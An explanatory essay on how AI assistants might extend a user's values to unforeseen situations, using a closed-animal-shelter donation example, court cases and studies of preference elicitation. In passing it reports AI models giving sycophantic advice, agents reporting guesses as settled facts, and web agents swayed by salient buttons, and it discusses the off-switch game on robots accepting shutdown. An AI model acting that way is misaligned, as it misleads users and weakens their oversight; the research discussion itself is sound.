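# How people want AI systems to extend their values to new situations

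## What it means to extend someone's values to a new situation

An AI assistant that acts for someone works from a limited record of that person's instructions, choices, and perhaps a few stated reasons. Eventually it meets a case the record doesn't cover. Extrapolation means using what the assistant knows of a person's values to judge a case to which the person never applied them. An extrapolation policy is a rule for what the assistant does when the person's known preferences don't settle the case. Which policy people want is partly an empirical question and partly a philosophical one, and there is little direct evidence on it.

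Take a woman who has told her AI assistant to give $200 a month to the animal shelter in her town. She goes travelling, and while she is away the shelter closes. The next payment falls due in three days. She never said what should happen if the shelter closed, and the possibility probably never crossed her mind. The assistant has four responses open to it:

- Prediction. The assistant judges that she would pick the shelter in the next town, and sends the $200 there.
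- Deference, which means leaving the decision to the person, usually by asking before acting. The assistant messages her and waits.
- Conservatism, which means choosing the cautious, reversible or status quo option when the person's values are unclear. The assistant keeps the $200 in her account until she returns. She can still give it away then, whereas a charity that has received money by mistake may not send it back.
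- Idealization, which means replacing a person's actual preferences with those the person would have under better conditions. The assistant gives the $200 to the charity she would choose if she knew more, which may be one she has never heard of.

In practice these four overlap. If a payment comes due while she is on a two-week trek without a signal, the deferring assistant can't get an answer, and whatever it does next will be one of the other three things. Assistants can also be more or less open about their predictions. *AgentHabit* (2026), a scheme for describing how AI agents behave on everyday tasks, separates agents that go ahead and flag their assumptions from agents that go ahead and treat a guess as established. An assistant that reports "the shelter closed, so I sent this month's money to the one in the next town" has made the same prediction as one that reports "shelter donation: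 done", but only the first report gives her a reason to object.

### Why her instruction cannot settle the matter

The woman might have set up the payment to help animals, to help her town, or to help this particular shelter. All three purposes led to the same $200 while the shelter was open, but now they lead to different choices. If she wants to help animals, the shelter in the next town will do, and so might a national charity. If she wants to help her town, the food bank two streets away is a better choice than a shelter twenty miles away. And if she adopted her dog at the old shelter and gave out of loyalty to the people who ran it, her reason for giving is gone, and perhaps she should keep the money.

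A longer record of the same kind would not help. Say she had paid for five years. Bayes' rule gives the odds between two hypotheses after some evidence:

odds after = odds before × P(payments | help animals) / P(payments | help my town)

All sixty payments are equally likely under both purposes, so the fraction equals 1 and the odds are the same as before the first payment. The assistant would learn more from a single donation to the food bank than from another five years of the standing order.

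*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) distinguishes two difficulties that both arise in this case. The first, underdetermination, is that one piece of behaviour fits many values. For example, a man who takes a can of anchovies off the shelf may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and believe that the can holds tuna. The second, the "value generalization problem", is that people care about far more outcomes than they ever get to show an attitude towards. In de Font-Reaulx's notation, a person's values form a function V over outcomes, and the values the person manages to communicate form a subset S. An AI's model of the person's values, V′, can agree with V everywhere on S and still be wrong outside it. For this woman, S includes "the shelter is open" but not "the shelter has closed".

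De Font-Reaulx is nonetheless hopeful. People often predict one another's values on matters that never came up, such as whether a stranger would want scorpions in the bedroom. De Font-Reaulx argues that they can do this because most of what a person values serves something the person values more basically. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) takes the compatible view that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so a preference is evidence about those things and a poor target in its own right. If that is correct, the assistant needs to know her reason for giving, which the instruction alone does not supply.

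Judges faced nearly the same problem with a real donor in *In the Matter of the Estate of Barbara Ellen Heinecke* (Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, 2024). Heinecke's 2012 will left a quarter of her residuary estate in equal shares to six charities. One was the New Jersey Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals, which mainly investigated animal cruelty and enforced the law against it. Legislation approved in 2018 gave that role to county prosecutors and municipal agencies. When Heinecke died in 2021, her will still named the society.

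A new corporation with the society's name claimed the money. It argued that Heinecke cared about animal welfare and that it still served that cause, mostly by educating the public. The trial court instead divided the share among the other charities in the same paragraph of the will, which included two wildlife organisations and a Christian relief body. The appeal judges rejected both the claim and the division. They thought that enforcing animal cruelty law had mattered to Heinecke, and told the trial court to search for organisations with missions "as similar as possible" to that purpose.

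One paragraph of Heinecke's will could be extended in three ways, each with some merit. The judges couldn't ask her what she meant, just as nobody can ask many patients who have lost capacity, and they knew little about her in particular. They relied on a legal presumption that someone who gives to a charitable corporation means to promote its purposes. This presumption is a sensible way to break a tie, but it is weak evidence that Heinecke herself had law enforcement in mind when she wrote down the society's name.

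### Stated, revealed, ideal and second-order preferences

"What she wants" is ambiguous even before anyone argues about evidence, because the word "preference" covers several things that can point to different charities.

A stated preference is what a person says they want. The woman's standing instruction is one, and if the assistant messages her, her reply will be another. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) points out that people may misreport their preferences and that the wording of a question can sway them, so the assistant should interpret her reply with care. New questions make these problems worse. According to the essay *One-step hypothetical preferences*, people hold few preferences in mind at any given moment, and a question about something they have never considered is especially likely to draw different answers at different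 times and when worded differently. The woman might say yes both to "Shall I send the money to the shelter in the next town?" and to "Shall I stop the donation, now that the shelter has closed?" A reader asked the essay's author whether such questions uncover hidden preferences or force people to make a choice, and the answer was "a bit of both". The woman's reply is still worth having, but the assistant should not assume that she had the preference before it asked.

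Her bank records and inbox may also show her revealed preferences, meaning what her choices suggest she wants. Suppose they show that she has passed over two appeals from the food bank and one from a national animal charity. She may be loyal to this shelter, but it is equally possible that she never opens appeals. Franklin and colleagues cite a formal result that an observer cannot learn both what people prefer and how rational they are from behaviour without making normative assumptions. Choices also carry reliable information only about situations people actually meet. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, illustrates this limit with emergencies, which may matter a great deal but are so rare that behaviour reveals little about what people want in them. The same limit applies on a smaller scale here, because she has never had to choose what to do about a closed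 shelter.

Suppose she doesn't know that the shelter in the next town has a year's funding in the bank, while a low-cost veterinary clinic in her own town is about to close because it is short a few hundred dollars a month. Had she known, she would have chosen the clinic. That is her ideal preference, meaning what she would want under better conditions, such as fuller information or longer thought. Some philosophers base their account of a person's good on this idea, in what they call full-information theories of value. In some psychology studies, the phrase simply means what people say they ideally want, such as to give $400. An assistant can learn that by asking her, but to learn that she would choose the clinic, it has to work out how information she lacks would change her mind.

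Her ideal preference also differs from her interest. Under a best-interest standard, the assistant would do what is good for her, whatever she would have chosen, so it might put the $200 into her pension. Ideal preferences raise hard cases when better information would overturn something the person plainly wants now. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of someone who values smoking only because they falsely believe it does little harm, and leaves open whether an AI should help that person smoke.

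Finally, the woman may have views about her own preferences. She has noticed that she gives to whichever charity last showed her a photograph of a sad dog, and she wishes she didn't. Her wish is a second-order preference, or meta-preference, meaning a preference about one's own preferences, including which of them should count. Franklin and colleagues argue that idealization depends on meta-preferences from the start. The usual conditions for an ideal preference are rational reflection, full information, freedom from pressure and enough time, and choosing those conditions already means taking a view on which preferences deserve weight. Another woman might feel that she is most herself when something moves her. Her reaction to the photograph would then give the assistant better evidence of her values than an hour she spent comparing charities in a spreadsheet. Franklin and colleagues also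 caution that a weak second-order preference should not automatically override a strong first-order one, which seems right.

### Where the money goes and how the assistant decides

The subject here is how the woman in the shelter case wants her assistant to work out where the $200 should go. People often confuse this with the question of where the money should go.

Two people can agree on what an AI should choose for them but disagree on its extrapolation policy, or how it should make that choice. Suppose two women would both, on reflection, send the $200 to the shelter in the next town. One is on holiday and would find a message about it a nuisance. The other would be furious if her money went anywhere without her say, even to the right place. A survey that asks people whether they liked what an AI chose for them therefore doesn't measure whether they liked how it chose.

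In the law of gifts, how a decision is made matters in itself, at least when the donor is alive. In *Bernard Adler v. SAVE*, Judge Fuentes (2013) wrote for the same New Jersey appeals court about a couple who had given an animal shelter near Princeton roughly $50,000 for rooms for large dogs and older cats in a planned new building. The shelter then merged with another charity and planned a much smaller building in a different township instead. The Adlers had never discussed with the shelter what should happen if it did not build the rooms. The shelter asked the court to let it spend the money on the nearest available purpose, much as courts do with gifts from donors who have died. The court refused and ordered it to return the money. The shelter could have met the couple's conditions, asked their consent to a new purpose, or returned the gift, but it had redirected the money "without even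 attempting to ascertain from plaintiffs" what they would regard as the nearest purpose.

The parallel is imperfect. The court found that the Adlers had attached conditions to their gift, which the woman never did, and that the new plans included no rooms of the kind they had paid for. A rule for charities also doesn't show what people want from software. But the judges did think that a charity should not simply guess what its donors would want while they are still alive.

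Researchers who build AI agents have also begun to treat the two questions separately. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test for agents that operate a user's phone, is mostly about filling in the task. It separates missing details that the agent can infer from the user's history, such as a stable habit, from those it can get only by asking, such as the circumstances of the present occasion. The test thus counts a question as needless when the history already holds the answer, whether or not the user would have liked to be asked. It also assumes that every missing detail has an intended value, but the woman may have formed no intention about a closed shelter. *PrefIx* (2026) addresses the user's wishes about the process itself. Its agent checks the user's earlier conversations for signs of how much confirmation they need, how sensitive they are about control, and what pace suits them, and then adapts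 its conduct.

The woman never told her assistant what to do about a closed shelter, and she probably never told it how to handle gaps in her instructions either. If the assistant infers how she wants gaps handled, it is extrapolating again, one level up. It could ask her once, when she sets it up, but she would have to answer in the abstract, about cases she has not yet met. Her answer may also not match her behavior. She may insist on approving every payment and then approve them all unread. A philosopher might argue that she ought to want something different from both. Stated preferences, behavior, and arguments about what people ought to want are three different kinds of evidence about extrapolation policies, and a finding of one kind cannot substitute for another.

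### Agents that act with less supervision

This mattered little when assistants only answered questions, because the person still had to act on the answer. In September 2026 OpenAI released dots, always-on personal agents that, according to OpenAI's *Introducing dots*, can work on their own and let the user review and approve actions. CBS News reported in *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* that they schedule meetings and make travel arrangements. In November they gained a way to pay. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes purchases that agents complete with the user's approval, at first only for Pro subscribers in the United States.

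Agents still make mistakes on much simpler matters than the shelter. In a Visa test reported in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026), 22 agents shopped for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, with 15 trips each, and only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents misread what the shopper wanted or did not know what to ask, such as whether the television had to work with games. The public seems wary. While 54% of adults have used AI for some shopping task, 23% trust it to handle transactions. That figure measures trust in general, so it doesn't show whether the other 77% would want an agent to ask more, hold back more or guess better.

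*Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) describes the difficulty as a new form of the principal-agent problem, economists' term for the trouble that arises when one party acts for another. The usual concern is that the agent has aims of its own, but even an AI without such aims can go wrong because people cannot fully articulate their preferences. An AI that only picks the next song, as de Font-Reaulx observes, needs to be right about very little, but the more things an AI can affect, the more it needs to understand accurately about the person's values. Very fast systems may leave people no time to give directions, and Gabriel concludes that they would need to make sound decisions by default in situations nobody foresaw.

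OpenAI expects users eventually to delegate purchases within parameters such as spending limits, categories or time periods, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026). Such limits cap how much a wrong guess can cost, but they do little to narrow the options the AI has to guess among. A rule that allowed $200 a month for charity would permit donations to the shelter in the next town, the food bank or the veterinary clinic.

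## Predicting a new choice from a person's statements, past choices and reasons

To predict what the woman would do with her $200, the assistant has to reason backwards from her record to her values, and then forwards from those values to the closed shelter. Bayes' rule covers the backward step, this time in a form that takes any number of candidates:

P(u | data) ∝ P(data | u) × P(u)

Here u is a candidate set of values, such as a wish to help animals, and the data are what the assistant has seen her say and do. P(u), the prior, is the probability of those values before the assistant looks at the data. P(data | u), the likelihood, is the probability that someone with those values would have produced the data. The assistant multiplies the two for each candidate and scales the results to add up to 1, which gives P(u | data), the posterior.

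Her payments to the shelter were not enough to tell the candidates apart. But suppose she also gave $50 to the food bank last winter. The numbers in the table are invented.

| What she cares about most | Prior | Chance she would give to the food bank | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping animals | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Helping her town | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| This particular shelter | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

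To predict her next choice, suppose the probability that she would now choose the food bank is 0.7 if she cares most about her town, 0.05 if animals, and 0.1 if the shelter (these numbers are also invented). The average probability is 0.52 when weighted by the posterior, compared with 0.26 when weighted by the prior. Knowing about one $50 gift therefore doubles the estimated probability that she would choose the food bank, but an assistant that sent the money there would still be wrong almost half the time.

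A likelihood such as 0.60 usually comes from a rule about how people choose. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, use a common one called the softmax rule:

P(choose A) = e^(U(A)/τ) / (e^(U(A)/τ) + e^(U(B)/τ))

U(A) and U(B) measure how much the person values each option, and τ, the "temperature", measures how erratically they choose. If A is worth one unit more than B, the person picks A 73% of the time when τ is 1, but only 56% of the time when τ is 4. The food bank gift is therefore better evidence of a woman's values if she plans her giving than if she gives to whoever asks.

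People seem to predict one another's choices in a roughly Bayesian way, updating their expectations as they see more choices. In experiments by Stanley and colleagues, one player chose between two ways of splitting money with another. The other player guessed the choice, saw it, and guessed again in the next round. A Bayesian model fitted the guesses better than non-Bayesian alternatives and more than 15,000 models that sorted people into types. Stanley and colleagues don't claim that the brain literally performs these calculations.

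The guessers also started from a mistaken assumption, that people dislike getting less than the other player more than they dislike getting more. The choosers felt the reverse. An assistant that starts from general assumptions about people can make the same kind of mistake about all its users, and it will keep making that mistake about users it has little information on.

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) argues that people construct preferences as they go, from memories, social context and their sense of who they are, rather than having a fixed u for an observer to find. On this view, someone who plays rock at one time and electronic music later has changed, and a model that assumes stable tastes fails. A modeller can let u drift over time, but must then give old evidence less weight. The objection is stronger in the shelter case, where the woman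 may not have a view yet. The assistant then has to predict what view she would reach, which is harder than inferring a settled taste.

### Choices compared with written instructions

In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, the economists Keaton Ellis and Wanying Huang tested whether it is better to learn from what a person says or from what the person does. Each subject chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, with known prizes and probabilities. The subject then wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose on their behalf, with their earlier choices in view and at least a minute to write. Finally, the subject faced 13 new, similar pairs.

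For each of the 267 subjects in the analysis, Ellis and Huang set up two agents on Claude Opus 4.5. One received the 13 choices and the other received the prompt. The researchers judged the agents by how often they matched the subject's new choices. Subjects had reason to take the task seriously because an agent's decisions could determine their bonus, but they did not know that their new choices would be used to judge the agents.

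| What the agent knew about the subject | New choices it matched |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Two choices on easy problems | 68% |
| The subject's own prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices | 74% |

Predictions based on the 13 choices were three percentage points more accurate than those based on the prompt, a small but statistically reliable difference. Two choices were enough to match the prompt if they came from the harder problems. Nearly everyone chooses alike on the easy ones, so those answers reveal little about the person. As the first row shows, an agent that knew nothing about the person was right 65% of the time, so the 13 choices added nine points and the prompt added six.

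The subjects' prompts did worse than their choices, but prompts that Claude wrote from the same 13 choices did about as well as the choices themselves. Claude's prompts averaged 1,546 characters, against 239 for the subjects', and referred more often to expected value, where subjects wrote about the "highest" prize or the best "chance". When Ellis and Huang repeated the exercise with GPT-5.4, its prompts did no better than the subjects', but GPT-5.4 reached 74% when it worked from Claude's. Evidently someone's preferences can be described well in words, but most people can't do it in a few minutes.

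Some people's choices were harder to predict than others'. Someone might prefer a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $40, yet prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four, which should not change the person's preference under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. Economists call such reversals Allais effects. Ellis and Huang looked for four effects of this family in each subject's first round. Each additional effect was associated with a 4.1-point drop in the prompt agent's match rate, but only a 2.6-point drop for the agent that was given the subject's choices. They suggest that these subjects have more complicated preferences, which are hard to describe but are still reflected in their choices.

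The subjects also had to pick one of the two agents to act for them. Excluding those whose agents tied, 56% picked the more accurate one, which is not reliably better than chance. Most people (82%) picked an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so the poor choices came from wrong expectations. Those who chose the prompt agent believed it was more accurate, but for them it was less accurate on average. A user who asks an assistant to follow instructions and ignore past behaviour may therefore be mistaken about which works better. The user may also have another reason, such as wanting the final say, and an accuracy test cannot distinguish between these reasons.

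An agent that has both a person's statements and their past choices needs a way to settle conflicts between them. When the prompt and the choices pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the prompt 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. Ellis and Huang connect this difference to how the two companies train their models. The two models would therefore weigh users' statements against their choices differently, and probably few users would know it.

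Larger attempts to predict individuals have also had trouble improving on a baseline. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) covers 19 studies in which AI models stood in for particular people, using each person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. The twins' answers correlated only weakly with the real ones (0.20 on average) and were only modestly more accurate than those of the same model without the personal information. The paper also cites a more encouraging study, in which twins built from two-hour interviews predicted people's answers to a standard social survey 85% as accurately as those people reproduced their own earlier answers. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested predictions of personality questionnaires and found that in many tests the models had low average errors because they stayed close to what people in general would answer. An assistant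 with a high match rate may therefore have a user whose choices are typical, rather than an accurate picture of that user.

### What lotteries can show about moral values

The lottery experiment shows that people leave useful information out of their instructions and misjudge how well those instructions work. Both problems probably also arise with moral values, which are no easier to put into words than attitudes to risk.

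The match rates may not carry over to the woman's case. Attitude to risk is fairly simple to learn. A standard economic model that estimated each subject's risk aversion from the 13 choices matched 75% of the new choices, about the same as Claude. The new lotteries also closely resembled the old ones. Nothing in the woman's record resembles a closed shelter, and no single number describes how she would choose between the next town's animals and her own town's food bank.

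A lottery also involves only outcomes, which are how much money the chooser gets and how likely it is. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) points out that decision theory defines preferences over outcomes, whereas the moral preferences researchers try to elicit are judgements about actions. The woman might think dropping a commitment is wrong even if the same animals get fed either way, and an assistant that knew exactly how she ranks outcomes would still miss that.

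People also answer some moral questions inconsistently, especially controversial ones. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney, and repeated some of the questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. On questions where nearly everyone agreed, people in the second of the two studies gave their usual answer about 99% of the time. On controversial questions, people changed their answers 10–18% of the time across the two studies, and more often when they found the decision difficult. A predictor that always gives the same answer to a question can't be right more often than the person gives their usual answer, so on some controversial questions even the best such predictor would be wrong about one time in seven. When Boerstler and colleagues fitted statistical models to different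 sessions with the same person, the models also made different predictions.

Some of that inconsistency is noise, but some of it comes from people reconsidering their views. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the public about similar kidney cases. Four changed their opinions during the conversation, and six said they were unsure of their judgements, with some adding that more information might change their minds. Ten treated a patient's characteristics in ways that a simple weighted sum would miss, for instance by counting a characteristic only past some threshold. An assistant that averaged a person's answers from before and after a change of mind would arrive at a view the person never held. A lottery subject can also change their mind, but in a moral case the person may say that the first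 answer was wrong, and the assistant should then stop using it as evidence of what they value.

### When people misjudge their own reasons

When choices fit many values, we can ask people for their reasons, but Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) found in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* that these reasons can be poor guides to what people choose. Fifty people who handle email at work compared a total of 750 pairs of invented emails and said which email in each pair they would rather have an AI draft. The emails varied in urgency, the effort a reply would take, the sender's importance, and whether the request was routine. The participants then ranked these four factors by how much each had mattered to them.

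When Lai and colleagues asked participants what mattered to them, they ranked urgency first. Across the 16 emails, however, urgency had a correlation of about zero with how strongly people wanted help, while effort had a correlation of about 0.6. Lai and colleagues also predicted the participants' choices with three sets of weights. Predictions using weights based on the rankings were correct 57.7% of the time, slightly less often than those using equal weights (58.9%). Weights based on behaviour gave the most accurate predictions, at 61.3%.

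The result is weaker than Lai and colleagues' phrase "preference inversion" suggests. The average ranks for urgency and effort were nearly tied, at 2.06 and 2.18. The behavioural weights also had an advantage in predicting the 750 comparisons because they were derived from those same comparisons. Urgency may also have affected choices in two opposite directions. Participants seemed to want help with urgent routine emails and to avoid it for urgent unfamiliar ones. Those effects would cancel out in an average, although the study was too small to confirm the pattern.

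Participants mentioned urgency in 20% of the explanations they gave while choosing, but 66% of participants mentioned it in the survey at the end. Lai and colleagues suggest two possible causes, that stressful emails are easier to remember and that "I had a deadline" sounds more professional than "I didn't feel like writing it". If either is right, an assistant would have grounds to ask for a person's reason soon after a choice, and to check that reason against later choices.

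*Recon* (2026), a method for modelling users, makes a related distinction between the reasoning that led to a choice and a rationalization, an explanation constructed afterwards to fit it. If a person orders orange juice, "I was feeling thirsty" and "I like orange juice" both fit, but only the second explains why the person didn't order water, so it is the better guide to the next order. Similarly, "I wanted to do some good" is true of the woman but doesn't help predict her next choice, while "I wanted to help animals" at least rules out the food bank.

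### Following the value or the surface feature

The assistant must often infer the reason for a person's choices. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who keeps choosing doctors who take the time to explain treatment options, even when that means a longer wait for an appointment. By coincidence, all of these doctors practise family medicine. A healthcare assistant could conclude that the patient wants a say in treatment, or that the patient likes family doctors. Both conclusions fit the past choices, but they favour different doctors when the assistant has to choose between a specialist who explains things well and a family doctor who doesn't.

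The benchmark deliberately creates this coincidence in a user's past choices, then reverses it in the choice to be predicted. A language model receives 5, 20 or 40 choices by an invented user, who might always prefer an AI tool that avoids harming people and writes formally to one that treats people justly and writes casually. The model then has to predict whether the user would choose a tool that avoids harm but writes casually or one that is just but writes formally. If it predicts the first, it has followed the value rather than the writing style.

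On average, the nine models followed the underlying value in 30% of trials, and every model scored below the 50% expected by chance. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the rate to 25%, apparently because the models' written reasoning focused on the surface features. Explicit instructions to follow the underlying value raised the rate only to 33%.

Going from 5 examples to 40 also made almost no difference, and it shouldn't have, because the examples, like the woman's sixty payments, fit both explanations equally well. The prediction therefore has to come from the model's prior assumptions about people. In effect, the benchmark measures those assumptions, and in these nine models they favored style.

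That wasn't necessarily a mistake, because people do care about style, and Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that the value isn't always the right prediction. They call the perfect coincidence a worst case and consider differences between models more informative than the raw rate. When they told human volunteers which value a user held, the volunteers predicted the user's choice 91% of the time. But no volunteers did the models' task of working out the value from examples, so there is no human score to compare with the 30%. The 33% is harder to excuse, because those models had been told to follow the value and only had to identify it. The two errors also differ in how serious they are. A patient can more easily put up with a doctor from the wrong specialty who listens than with one from the right specialty who doesn't.

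All nine models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3, are now old. In *Towards Natural Personalization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on whether they could apply a preference in a new domain where the same reason holds. For example, someone who buys cruelty-free, eco-friendly cosmetics may also want eco-friendly cleaning products. The models did worse at this than at following the original preference. However, GPT-4.1 generated the users and their preferences, so a "correct" extension reflects an AI's judgment of what is reasonable, and many real people who buy such cosmetics don't apply the same standard to their cleaning products.

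An agent that knows a person's values may still fail to act on them. In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026), web agents that had a user's values or concrete preferences changed their behaviour accordingly, but whatever stood out on the page still swayed them. The assistant might therefore send the woman's money to the next town's shelter because its page has a large red "Donate" button, not because of what it inferred about her purpose.

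### Sharing a person's reasons or their verdict

The assistant might correctly infer the woman's reason for giving and still reach a conclusion that she would not have reached herself. She might mind that more or less than the right conclusion reached for a reason she rejects. In the closest experiment so far, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026, *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*) gave 121 people in the United States and Britain a standard questionnaire about their values, followed by eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisors.

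In one dilemma, the participant has to choose between a close friend's thirtieth birthday party and preparing for an important presentation at work. The friend, Maya, is anxious about the party. For a participant who ranked care for others above achievement, the three advisors answered as follows:

- The advisor that shared both the verdict and the reasons said to go, because Maya needs a friend beside her.
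- The advisor that shared only the verdict said to go, because handling a packed schedule builds a reputation for competence.
- The advisor that shared only the reasons said to stay at home, because an exhausted guest can't give Maya real warmth.

Participants said which advisor they would want to ask about a similar decision. They chose the one that shared only their reasons 40% of the time, the one that shared both their reasons and their verdict 31%, and the one that shared only their verdict 29%.

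Participants then considered new tasks without seeing what the advisors would say. Six were everyday situations, such as apologizing to a friend, screening job applicants or dividing $1,000 among charities. For each, participants said which advisor they would consult and which they would allow to act for them, and they could refuse all three. They also said whether they would let an advisor draft their replies to five friends who wanted advice. Among those who accepted any advisor, the balance shifted by 12.9 points towards the advisor that shared both and away from the one that shared only reasons.

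The results don't fit well with the idea that people want the right reasons from an adviser and the right verdict from an agent. No advisor had a statistically reliable lead on the new tasks as a whole. The advisor that shared both a participant's reasons and verdicts was 6.7 points ahead of the one that shared only the reasons when people merely consulted it, and 1.6 points ahead when they let it act. So the shift toward the advisor that shared both appeared before the AI had any more power, and nearly vanished when the AI had the most. Another difference between the new tasks and the dilemmas may explain more. Participants could no longer read the replies, and people who must judge an advisor without seeing its replies may prefer the one that has agreed with them most.

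If people want an advisor to share their reasons, the advisor that shared both their verdict and their reasons should have beaten the one that gave the same verdict for different reasons. The gap was 1.9 points, well within chance. This counts against the idea, but participants may barely have noticed the difference in reasons, which weakens the evidence. When Park and colleagues showed separate annotators pairs of replies with the same verdict, the annotators rated the difference in reasons at 3.02 on a scale from 1 to 5.

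Another problem is that Park and colleagues inferred the verdicts from the questionnaire instead of asking participants what they would do in each dilemma. This is the kind of extrapolation at issue. Of the 121 participants, 88% ranked concern for others above personal success. As a result, in four of the eight dilemmas, the advisor that shared only their reasons usually recommended the self-interested option on unselfish grounds, such as staying at home for Maya's sake. Some participants may have wanted to stay at home all along and welcomed a kind reason for it. The preference for this advisor was stronger in these four dilemmas than in the others, which is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it.

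Park and colleagues favour a different explanation, that people asking for advice want a second perspective expressed in terms of what they care about. Other evidence on whether people like AI that disagrees with them is mixed. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people AI advice on 30 kinds of decision and found that they did not prefer more sycophantic advice, meaning advice that panders to their own views. This does not show that they wanted advice that disagreed with them. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a three-week study in which 1,364 people either discussed personal topics with an AI or were assigned to a group without one. Compared with people given a neutral AI, those given a sycophantic one became more inclined to seek its advice relative to that of friends and family, largely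 because they felt that it understood them. An advisor that argues from a person's own values may produce some of that feeling even when it disagrees.

A fourth advisor would have helped to separate these explanations. Park and colleagues wrote four replies to every dilemma but showed each participant only three, leaving out the one that shared neither the participant's verdict nor their reasons. An advisor giving that reply should beat the one that shared only the verdict if people mainly want a second perspective, but not if they mainly want their own reasons. Without that comparison, the 40% shows that people sometimes like to consult an AI that reaches a different conclusion from the one their measured values favour, but not that they would accept that conclusion as an extension of their own values.

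Participants turned down every advisor in 12% of the choices about consulting, 27% of those about drafting and 38% of those about acting. Drafting involved different situations, but consulting and acting used the same six tasks and the same three advisors, so the advisors' values were the same in both. Many people who would consult an AI about what to do would not let it act for them, even when it had shown that it shared both their values and their verdicts. The choices were hypothetical, and participants may have worried about blame, about mistakes they couldn't catch, or about losing control of the decision.

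## Asking the person before acting

The assistant can message the woman before it sends her $200 anywhere. It would probably learn more from her answer than from her payment history. But the message interrupts her holiday, and an assistant that checked with her about everything would save her very little work. An assistant that defers to its user therefore needs a way to tell which questions are worth asking.

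### When a question is worth its cost

Let u be the value to the woman of a donation to the shelter in the next town, compared with leaving the money in her account. Suppose the assistant thinks that u is +10 with probability 0.7, because she would be pleased, and −20 with probability 0.3, because she would be upset. (These numbers are invented.) If the assistant simply acts, the average result is:

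E[u] = 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1

If it asks first, and she approves the donation when u is positive and vetoes it when u is negative, the bad outcome turns into 0:

E[max(u, 0)] = 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

Asking is better by 6, so it is worthwhile as long as the interruption and the delay together are less than 6 points bad for her on the same scale. The table shows the same calculation for other probabilities. The gain is the difference between asking and the better of the other two options.

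| Probability that she would be pleased | Act | Do nothing | Ask | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | −11 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.70 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 6 |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 | 1 |
| 1.00 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

In the first row, the assistant would do nothing if it didn't ask, so asking allows a donation that she might welcome. In the last row, her answer has no value because it can't change what the assistant does.

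The gain is never negative, because E[max(u, 0)] is never less than max(E[u], 0). max(u, 0) is always at least as large as both u and 0, so its average is at least as large as the average of either. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proved this result while studying a different problem, whether a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot wants whatever the person wants but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while the person decides whether to press the switch. If the person is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad. Asking permission has the same structure, with a veto in place of the off switch.

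The person's veto can also reflect facts the AI doesn't know. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that even a robot that knows someone's values perfectly may lack crucial information that the person has. For example, the woman may have heard from a neighbour that the shelter in the next town is closing too.

If she vetoes sending the money to the next town's shelter, the assistant has avoided a mistake but still doesn't know whether she would like the food bank. Asking "Where should the money go?" might get a more useful answer than "Shall I send it to the next town?", but it requires her to do more of the thinking.

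### When the answer is a poor guide

The result depends on the person approving all the plans that are good for her and rejecting all others. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. It would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler an off switch.

Adults make mistakes too. Suppose the woman gives the wrong answer with probability e, perhaps because she reads the message in a hurry. In the original example, asking now yields:

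0.7 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.3 × e × (−20) = 7 − 13e

This is still more than the 1 from acting if e is below 6/13, or about 46%. Her answer has to be more reliable for asking to be better when the assistant is already confident that she would be pleased. If the assistant is 95% sure, asking yields 9.5 − 10.5e and acting yields 8.5, so asking is better only if she is wrong less than about 10% of the time.

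In practice, people probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues allow for this with the softmax rule. With a temperature of 10, the woman would turn down a welcome donation 27% of the time but approve an unwelcome one only 12% of the time. Asking would then yield about 4.4 in the original example, still well above the 1 from acting without asking. If the assistant was 95% sure that the donation was welcome, asking would yield 6.8, and going ahead without asking would be better.

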